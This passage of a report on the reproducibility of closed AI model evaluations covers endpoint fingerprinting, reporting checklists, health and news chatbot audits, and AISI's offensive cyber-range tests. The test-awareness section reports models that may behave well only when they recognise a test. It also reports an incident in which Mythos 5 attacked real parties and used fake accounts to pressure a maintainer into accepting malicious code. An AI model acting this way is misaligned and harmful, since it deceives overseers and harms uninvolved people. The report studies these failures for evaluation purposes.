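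The rank-based test needs a local copy of the model, which nobody outside the company has for closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Even for open-weight models, the test has trouble with honest hosts that use different settings. *API-TAIL* reports that when TokenRhythm raised the alarm threshold enough to tolerate such settings, the test had no chance, with 200 requests, of catching a host that secretly answered one request in ten with a cheaper model.

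TokenRhythm's own method first adjusts for a host's overall temperature, then counts the individual answers that are still unusual. In simulated audits, it caught cheating with the main examples of cheaper models 33% to 100% of the time, for less than 16 cents per audit in API charges. But in one setting it never caught an older release of the same model served by the developer's own platform. The comparison comes from the company that built the new method.

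### Tracking probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithm of each word's probability, called its logprob. Chauvin and colleagues realised that logprobs reveal small changes in a model much sooner than its words do. If the probability of a word falls from 60% to 58%, the model will usually write the same thing, but the logprob will show the change.

They send a single letter, "x", ask for one token in return, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Batching makes these numbers vary, so they repeat the request and compare averages. They use the same formula as for comparing answers, with each token's average log probability in place of each question's accuracy.

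To measure the method's sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, for example by fine-tuning the model slightly or deleting some of its weights. The table compares their method with two tests that use only text. The detection score is the chance that a test gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

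| Test | Detection score | Share of weights deleted before reliable detection | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the wording of answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | 1/2 | $146 |
| Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Tracking log probabilities | 0.92 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |

The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if the difference between one day and the next was far outside that endpoint's normal range. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The others included one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure and one in xAI's Grok 4.

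No provider confirmed any of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and that Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

They found no changes in the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. Over the combined 6.9 years of monitoring for these endpoints, the average rate for all providers would have produced about six changes. This is some of the best outside evidence that OpenAI's snapshots are fairly stable, and it suggests that a closed model run by its developer can be steadier than an open-weight model run by a cheap host.

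But the test examines only the first token after the letter "x", so it would probably miss a new filter for biology questions. It also cannot tell whether a change came from new weights or new hardware. The provider has to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter did. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which ruled out the cheapest form of the test on OpenRouter. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test prompt and return the old numbers.

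### Whether today's endpoint is last month's

Ristea and Mavroudis consider the same problem from a regulator's or auditor's point of view. A finding such as "this model refuses to help with cyberattacks" combines two claims. The first is that some system refused when the auditor tested it, and the second is that people who use the same model name today reach that system. With ordinary software, an auditor can check the second claim by computing a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, but a customer of a hosted model has no file to hash.

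The closest substitute was "system_fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returned with each answer and described as identifying the configuration behind it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names, using one account, one prompt, a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero. If a dated snapshot always ran on one configuration, it should have returned one code.

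Each of the four dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different codes. Even the steadiest, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, returned its most common code in only 18.8% of cases. The codes also suggest that requests for the undated name "gpt-4o" went to the August 2024 snapshot, although a newer one existed.

A different code doesn't necessarily mean different answers. OpenAI has never said exactly what the codes cover, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not test whether answers changed with them. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o returned 129 codes, yet Chauvin and colleagues had found no change in it between June and December 2025. Both results make sense if OpenAI always spreads requests over many slightly different setups, which would produce constant noise in the log probabilities rather than a change on a particular day. If so, an evaluation from last month is probably still a good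 guide to the snapshot, but an outsider cannot prove this from the codes. OpenAI has since marked the field that contains the codes as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

Ristea and Mavroudis see two ways to check which model a provider is running. The provider could run the model in a sealed part of the hardware that signs each answer and certifies which weights and settings produced it. This would settle the question for anyone who trusts the provider's initial setup, but it would be expensive, and the provider would have to agree. Testers could instead keep using probes like those above from outside. They wouldn't need permission, but they could only show that a match is more or less likely, and a provider that knows the probes can tune a new system to pass them.

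### What a study should record

Feuerriegel and colleagues published GUIDE-LLM, their reporting checklist for behavioural science, in June 2026. They started with 29 possible items and had experts vote on a shortened list. An item needed more than two thirds of the 80 votes in the final round, and 14 items passed.

| What authors should report | Share of experts in favour |
|---|---|
| Model name, provider, size, exact version and date of access | 100% |
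| Exact prompts | 98.8% |
| What the model was used for | 97.5% |
| Settings, such as temperature, and number of runs | 93.8% |
| System-wide instructions | 87.5% |
| Whether access was through an API, a website or a local copy, and whether each prompt was a separate call | 85.0% |
| How people checked the outputs | 85.0% |
| Code for calling the model | 85.0% |
| Any customisation of the model | 83.8% |
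| Whether the model remembered earlier sessions | 78.8% |
| How the authors processed the outputs | 77.5% |
| Handling of personal data | 75.0% |
| Degree of automation | 73.8% |
| Funding and other interests | 72.5% |

Two of the items most useful for closed models did not get enough votes to be compulsory and are now optional. Transcripts of the conversations got 66.2% (53 votes, one short of the threshold), and comparison with other models or methods got 48.8%. Several experts explained informally that they had voted against items because the items did not apply to every kind of study, not because they thought them unimportant. That is reasonable for a minimum standard across the behavioural sciences, but researchers who use a closed model should treat transcripts and comparisons as compulsory.

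Raw answers matter most because they still allow some checks after a host withdraws a model, as in Sarkar's study. Higton and colleagues recommend that researchers publish raw responses with the fullest available metadata. For a closed model, this means the full snapshot name, the date and time of each request, any codes the provider returned, and every refusal or switch to another model. Researchers should also record which settings the API didn't let them choose.

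When a paper tests an open-weight model alongside a closed one, later researchers can rerun the open-weight model to help tell a change in the closed model from a broken script. Suppose a paper reports 80% for a closed model and 65% for an open-weight model that the team ran itself. Three years later, another team gets 70% for the closed model and 65% for the open-weight one. The matching open-weight scores suggest that the prompts, code and marking still work, so the most likely explanation for the drop is a change in the closed model. This works only if somebody keeps the weights. Michaelov and colleagues advise authors to note where and when they downloaded an open-weight model, store a copy, and report their hardware and software.

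Michaelov and colleagues' paper includes a sample checklist for reviewers and readers as well as authors. It complements GUIDE-LLM, which is meant to make research transparent and deliberately doesn't specify which model to use, whereas Michaelov and colleagues want authors to defend their choice of model. For closed models, they think that reporting an approximate version and a date mainly helps readers see when they should definitely *not* assume that a model still behaves as described.

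Authors can repeat a small set of prompts at the beginning, middle and end of the study and publish the results. If the answers shift partway through, the authors can at least avoid pooling results from two different systems.

### What providers promise

OpenAI gives notice periods and says its snapshots are stable, but it doesn't specify exactly what stays fixed. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID will never change, and that any updated version will get a new ID. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, this has applied to names without a date, such as claude-opus-4-8. With earlier models, such names could move to a newer snapshot.

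According to the same document, Anthropic may change the router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks words without changing the model ID. The company says these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. The differences may well be minor for a study of arithmetic, but a new classifier could change the main result of a study of how often a model refuses medical questions.

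A model can become unavailable to some researchers before its retirement date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but in August 2025 its *Model Deprecations* defined a deprecated model as one that existing customers could use until retirement and new customers could not use. Under that rule, a team that had never used a deprecated model could not check someone else's paper on it, though the paper's authors could still rerun their tests until the model was retired.

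Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) goes further than a notice period by promising to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them, but says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It has not committed to letting outsiders use retired models, although it is exploring this for a few of them.

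Even a careful report cannot restore access to a retired model, prove that the provider served the same system throughout, or show what was in the training data. If Anthropic reopened a retired model, another team could use a good record of the original test to send the same prompts to the same weights. But Anthropic has promised to preserve only the weights, so the team might still be unable to recreate the filters and hidden instructions used in that test.

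## Tests of commercial systems in the tasks people use them for

In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested commercial chatbots on two tasks people already use them for, giving health advice and answering questions about the news. Companies soon replaced many of the models, so most of the published error rates describe systems that few people use now, but the findings about how people use the answers remain more relevant.

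### People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever source they liked.

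When tested alone on the same situations, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who worked with those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than people without a chatbot. A health service considering sending patients to a chatbot before its phone line could use this result directly, whereas a test of the models alone would have misled it.

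Much of the gap came from the conversations. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), about half of the mistakes seemed to start with users, who left out their most relevant symptoms or other information. OpenAI replied that it had phased out the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions, citing internal data.

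This is a fair objection to the error rates but a weaker one to the explanation, because patients know no more than before about which symptoms matter. A newer model could make up for that by asking about those symptoms. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for relevant context and at recognising when someone may need urgent care. So even this finding may become outdated, but showing that would take another trial with people, because the models in the first trial also did well when tested without users.

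There is some evidence that a chatbot's design can help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health App. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that guided people through preparing for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health, and more of the agents' users said they felt prepared. But people who feel prepared may still not tell the doctor the right things. Research on self-triage, where people decide for themselves how urgently they need care, has a similar weakness. It relies largely on what people say they intend to do, not on whether they follow the advice, according to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health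 purposes*.

A health service also cannot assume that a newer model gives better advice. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 OpenAI models the same 45 cases, ten times each, between January 2025 and January 2026. The cases came from people who had described their symptoms online, and the models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. Accuracy did not improve overall with newer releases, and the best model, o1-mini, was correct 74% of the time.

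When the models erred, they still usually recommended too much care. Seventy percent of the errors were in cases where the patient could safely have waited at home. Recommending too much care accounted for all of gpt-3.5-turbo's errors, 69% of o4-mini-high's, and 99% of those made by GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. Kopka and colleagues used an API and no patients, so they did not repeat the trial by Bean and colleagues. GPT-5.5 came out too late for them to include. But a tendency that appears in models released years apart is a better guide to how the next model will behave than any single model's accuracy.

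### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* explains that they used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants, and compared the 960 answers with the urgency levels that three physicians had chosen. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases.

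In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the 52% to 33 errors in 64 answers about variants of only four cases. Two cases described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The variants changed details such as the patient's race and gender, but not the illness. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 answers about asthma, but in only 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. A physician who reviewed the cases for the retest also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient.

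According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected instead that the test did not reflect typical use, because people are supposed to ask follow-up questions and add context. The test instructed the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), without asking anything first.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same cases, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The table shows the share of answers about the four emergencies that fell below D.

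| Wording of the case | Model answers with a letter | Model answers in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

The models score much worse when they answer in their own words, mostly because someone then has to convert the answer to a letter. With the patient-style wording, every answer scored as not urgent enough had been given a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The scale has no letter for what the models had typically advised, which was to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high.

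In an earlier experiment with a different description of asthma, the effect was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words. Neither format, then, consistently produces better results. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the answers in the models' own words depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a question for the patient. A test that stops after one message therefore leaves out what the model would have said after the patient replied.

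The retest doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, because it tested other models through their APIs. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where the team works. On the basic variant of the four emergencies, ChatGPT Health had underestimated one, but four cases are too few for a comparison.

A regulator could reasonably use the original study to ask OpenAI how its product handles asthma and what happens after the first message. It should not use the 52% to estimate how many emergencies the product would miss in a year. The figure also comes from the model OpenAI was running at the time, and the company has since announced changes to ChatGPT's health answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues likewise expect the effect of the answer format to last longer than their own percentages.

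Users can't easily catch these mistakes by asking the model how sure it is. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), models asked to rate their confidence in each answer rated it high 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they underestimated.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger test of consumer products. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of 30 questions in late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities.

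They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini raised the overall rate because 76% of its answers had significant problems, compared with about 34% for the other three products together. Most of Gemini's problems were with sources. All four products had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

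The test differed somewhat from ordinary use because each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Most people wouldn't ask for this, and it may have produced some of the sourcing errors. The journalists were also judging how the products treated their own employers' work. Even so, anyone can easily verify many of the mistakes. When asked in late May who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer. Francis had died in April, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer that named him as Pope.

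A school deciding what to tell pupils about chatbots could learn more from the differences between questions than from the overall 45%. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, against 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The products did worse on stories that were changing quickly, and that pattern seems more likely to hold after an update than any product's score.

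The BBC had run a similar test on the same four products in December 2024, which allowed a rough comparison. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If the answers were independent, chance would rarely produce a drop that large, although it could easily explain the fall in accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. The BBC had also changed the questions and switched from paid to free versions of three products. Free versions are usually no better than paid ones, so the overall improvement is probably real, but its exact size is unknown.

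It is also hard to say what improved. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve. Copilot and Perplexity did not disclose which model they used in the second round, so researchers have no named model to rerun for half of the products. ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4o. Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash, but by July 2026 researchers approximating the Gemini app were choosing version 3.5.

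A newer test of a narrower skill gave more favourable results. The US broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The questions contained false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, such as the claim that Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

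In late 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading models repeated false claims 35% of the time. The NPR and NewsGuard tests may have used different questions and products, so comparing their results doesn't establish that chatbots have become more resistant to propaganda. The NPR test also doesn't replace the EBU's, because a chatbot can reject a false story and still link to the wrong page.

The effect of a bad link depends on whether readers open it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. If that is roughly right, most readers would not find out when a source doesn't support the answer. People's habits may change too, but they don't change as soon as a company releases a new model.

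### The API and the consumer product

The broadcasters tested the products the public uses, while Kopka and colleagues and Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent their questions through APIs. An API makes large tests practical. If typing in each case by hand and saving the answer took three minutes, Kopka's team would have needed 495 hours to collect its 9,900 answers. An API also gives researchers more control over the version and settings, and lets them make sure that nothing carries over from one question to the next.

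But an API may leave out the part of the product that causes the error. If a model's training ended before April 2025 and it can't search the web, we would expect it to name Francis as the current pope. The same answer from a product with web search is a failure of the product, and only a test of the product can find it.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) used three API models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In the baseline condition, the models received only the patient's messages, without a system prompt or tools. In the other condition, they also received an instruction about how to handle a patient seeking care. Because nothing else changed, the comparison is a good way to measure the instruction's effect. It is a weaker guide to what ChatGPT's users get, because ChatGPT has its own instructions. The trial in the Google Health App suggests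 that such instructions can considerably affect the quality of a health conversation.

The same paper used another language model to play the patient in two of its cases. A simulated patient can withhold important facts until the chatbot asks for them, whereas a fixed script reveals them on schedule regardless. This improves on a single message, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict how real people would fail, so they cannot replace real people in testing.

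A tester with a limited budget can start by putting, say, 100 questions to both the product, using a fresh account, and the API. If the results are close, the API is probably good enough for a larger test of that task. If they differ, advice for users of the product should not draw on API results, however many the tester collects. The comparison needs repeating from time to time because the company can update the product and the API separately.

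### Whether audits only help companies patch their products

Rogers worried that companies would patch only the specific failures researchers reported. A harsher version of this objection is that auditors work for the companies for free, collecting test cases that the companies then fix and present as progress while the underlying weakness remains. The EBU even published a toolkit to help developers fix the problems it had found.

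The best-known evidence on this comes from software that analyses faces, where researchers later went back to see what had changed. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three closed commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but two of them misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

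Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
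| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their errors fell most for the group the audit had found they served worst. This suggests that an audit can help users. Being named did not guarantee a full fix, however, as IBM's service still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women.

The two audits can't show whether the improvements extended to other kinds of photographs. Both used the same official portraits of politicians, which made the before-and-after comparison clean. But a company could have tuned its service to photographs like these without improving its results much on a blurred picture from a shop camera.

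They can't establish that publicity caused the repairs either. Amazon and Kairos weren't tested the first time, and their high error rates suggest that companies left out of an audit may feel less pressure to improve. But without earlier results for comparison, they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point. The three named companies may have been planning better versions anyway. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, cite the re-audit as an example of how well-publicised audits have occasionally changed deployed models, and they warn that gathering information doesn't guarantee accountability. A lower error rate also doesn't settle whether anyone should use software to guess people's gender.

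Auditors can test for patching by adding new cases when they repeat an audit. Suppose a chatbot gets 30% of 100 health questions wrong, and a year later the auditors ask the same 100 questions and 100 new ones of the same kind and difficulty. If the error rate is now 5% on the old questions and 28% on the new ones, the company has mostly fixed the answers to the questions it was tested on. If it is about 5% on both, patients are better off, whatever the company's motives were. New cases matter more for chatbots than they did for the face services, because those services had only two possible answers to each photograph, while a chatbot can be wrong about the same illness in countless wordings.

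The complaint about free labour is fair, since the journalists and doctors who mark the answers do work that the companies could pay for. But a published audit also informs buyers, regulators and competitors, which a company's private test does not. Without outside tests, the public could have compared the trial by Bean and colleagues only with OpenAI's internal data.

### Repeated tests of changing products

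Even a re-audit covers only two points in time. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that this is too few for chatbots that answer questions about politics. The answers can change from week to week without a new model, for instance because a web search returns different pages, and they leave little trace. A researcher can't query ChatGPT in December to find out what it was telling voters about registration in October.

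Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, sends the same questions on hundreds of topics to language models every week. It recorded a possible rise in GPT-4.1's refusals to answer prompts about Israel in August 2025. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, but its refusals returned to normal a week later. A researcher who tested GPT-5 only during the increase would have reported an unusually cautious model.

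Metaxa and Engler say these results can't prove what caused the changes. Chance is one possibility, since weekly tests on hundreds of topics are bound to produce some false alarms. They recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, 20 attempts will usually give a refusal rate between 10% and 50%, which is precise enough to detect a jump to 80% but not a rise to 40%. Asking 20 different prompts on the same topic 20 times each narrows the usual range to about 26% to 34%, as long as the results for different prompts are independent.

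Repeated testing gets expensive. Asking one question on each of 300 topics 20 times a week produces 312,000 answers a year per model, and testing other languages or devices adds more. Metaxa and Engler want companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and foundations and universities to share the infrastructure. They also want legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits, because some social media companies have taken legal action against people who studied them.

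Personalisation is harder to deal with, because ChatGPT and several of its competitors can now remember a user's job, location and earlier conversations. Tests that always use a blank account track the default answer, which perhaps few regular users see. Testers could set up accounts with different invented histories, or ask volunteers to share their real conversations. Invented histories let testers change one detail at a time, while real conversations include histories that no tester would think to invent, but collecting them raises privacy problems.

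Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has also started a series of reports from its AI benchmark, beginning with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. In its press release on the news study, EBU (2025) called for ongoing independent monitoring. If the BBC had put the same questions to the same free products every month between its two rounds, it would have known much better how much the answers had improved and when, though monitoring doesn't make closed models reproducible.

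## Outside safety tests of the most capable closed models

The audits of health and news chatbots tested products that anyone could use. Testing the public version is a poor way to find out whether a model could break into a company's network, because that version is supposed to refuse. A refusal shows that the safeguards held against one prompt, but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Government institutes and a few specialist groups therefore test versions that ordinary customers cannot get.

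### What official testers receive

AISI tests leading models before and after release, and the US government has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's test conditions as "deliberately permissive", with some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says this is standard for cybersecurity tests.

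AISI can also read a model's full reasoning, while companies often show customers only a summary. AISI's researchers had the full reasoning of every model they analysed when they compared models from Anthropic and OpenAI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

Some customers get part of this access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Anthropic vets the people and organisations that use Mythos directly. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for approved security specialists.

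Turning the filters off removes part of the credit assignment problem, because testers know that a filter didn't cause a failure. But they are then testing a system that most people never use.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's most striking result so far came from Zero Energy, a simulated computer network, or cyber range, that a model can attack without harming anyone. It represents a made-up company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The work took five months.

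Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weak route, so each model had to find its own way through. AISI gave each model one goal, to take administrative control of the research part of the network, and no further guidance.

AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. The table also includes the median times and costs that Zorz took from the technical report.

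| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). News reports often led with figures from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50.

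If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is p, the chance of 12 straight successes is p^12, which falls below 5% when p is less than about 0.78. After 12 successes in 12 runs, AISI can therefore be fairly confident that the model would solve Zero Energy at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so the calculation gives no bound for any other network, just as 300 notes from the heart clinic gave none for the children's ward.

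GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret because, as AISI accepts, Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. The Astra models did much better in AISI's setup, but that doesn't show that Sol lacks the ability altogether.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

- OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards were off.
- The network had automatic protections, but no security staff or AI system watched for intruders and responded.
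- AISI had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it worked badly with the simulation software, and the computers lacked security updates from September onwards.
- A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

The setup mistake matters most for interpreting the result because, according to AISI, it in effect gave the models a foothold inside the network, though they still had no passwords. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network once they are partly inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

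The test had no defenders, so AISI also couldn't learn whether the models would have avoided detection. An attack that takes 15 hours gives a competent security team a long time to notice it. On the other hand, the network was small and had no real users or cloud services, which removed some of the ways attackers commonly get in. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

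### The bearing on OpenAI's risk rating

OpenAI rates the danger of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is "Critical". A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

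Zero Energy is relevant to the case from practical use. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, before the model's public release. OpenAI launched the model a few days later with a Critical rating. AISI says its results support that rating for both Astra models.

How strongly they support it depends on whether Zero Energy was "hardened". The security company Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI's 11 successes don't necessarily contradict this, even though a success normally counts for more than a failure, because the setup mistake and the missing updates made Zero Energy less secure than AISI had intended.

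This uncertainty probably didn't matter much to OpenAI's decision. Before it released the first Astra model, the company had said that its early tests could not rule out the Critical level. A company that strengthens its safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger doesn't need proof that every part of the definition applies. AISI's result is considerably stronger than that standard requires.

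### Could anyone else repeat it?

An outsider could afford to run the models, since 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost come to about $2,000. But the outsider would also need the range, or another that took months to build, and a version of the model without safeguards. The public version is no substitute because of its refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

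Approved security specialists could come closer, because OpenAI gives them a version that refuses less. But OpenAI still monitors their use, and they can't check that this version matches the one AISI tested before release. They could not reproduce the study, but they could replicate it in the ACM's sense by building a different hardened network and testing whether the model can take that over too.

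By the standards of Rogers or of Michaelov and colleagues, this result is a poor basis for a general theory of how language models solve problems. But the people who had to act on it needed to decide whether to wait for confirmation, and waiting wrongly could do far more harm than acting wrongly. If the setup mistake largely explains the result and the models cannot get into a hardened network from outside, OpenAI would have vetted some customers unnecessarily, and some businesses would have tightened their security earlier than they had to. If the result is right and everyone had waited for a second laboratory to confirm it, attackers might have had months to use similar models against unprepared companies.

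On the day AISI published, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in AI models changes the risks for all organisations.

Claims about the speed of progress need more than one unrepeated test. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Seven months later, two models had beaten Zero Energy, a network with much stronger defences. This caught AISI off guard, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But AISI cannot measure how much harder Zero Energy is, so nobody can calculate a rate of improvement from the two results. To do that, AISI would have to run older and newer models on the same simulated networks, and the older closed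 models will not be available indefinitely.

AISI could also be wrong in ways that no reader can detect. It might have misread a log, or the company might have supplied a model that differed from the one it later sold. A second institute with the same access would help check for both problems, and OpenAI wouldn't have to release the weights to everyone.

### Evidence that outsiders can partly check

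Some evidence about the hacking ability of closed models is easier to check than Zero Energy. If somebody reports a flaw in a public program, its maintainers can confirm it, whether a person or a model found it. Readers can also check a claim of progress if the testers publish how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, although readers have to trust that no failures were left out.

The name "Mythos Preview" also covered more than one version. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that, in AISI's tests, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so these figures are weak evidence of improvement. The newer version also solved an industrial control simulation that no model had solved before,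 which is better evidence.

### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make reassuring results less reliable. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a safety test may behave differently when it sees no sign of one. Test awareness matters little when a model succeeds at something hard, because the model cannot fake an ability it lacks.

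An accident at AISI in July 2026 led to some of the most detailed evidence on this. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, which had access to the open internet. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so the other models had one in 79. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and set up fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had no connection to the test, into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

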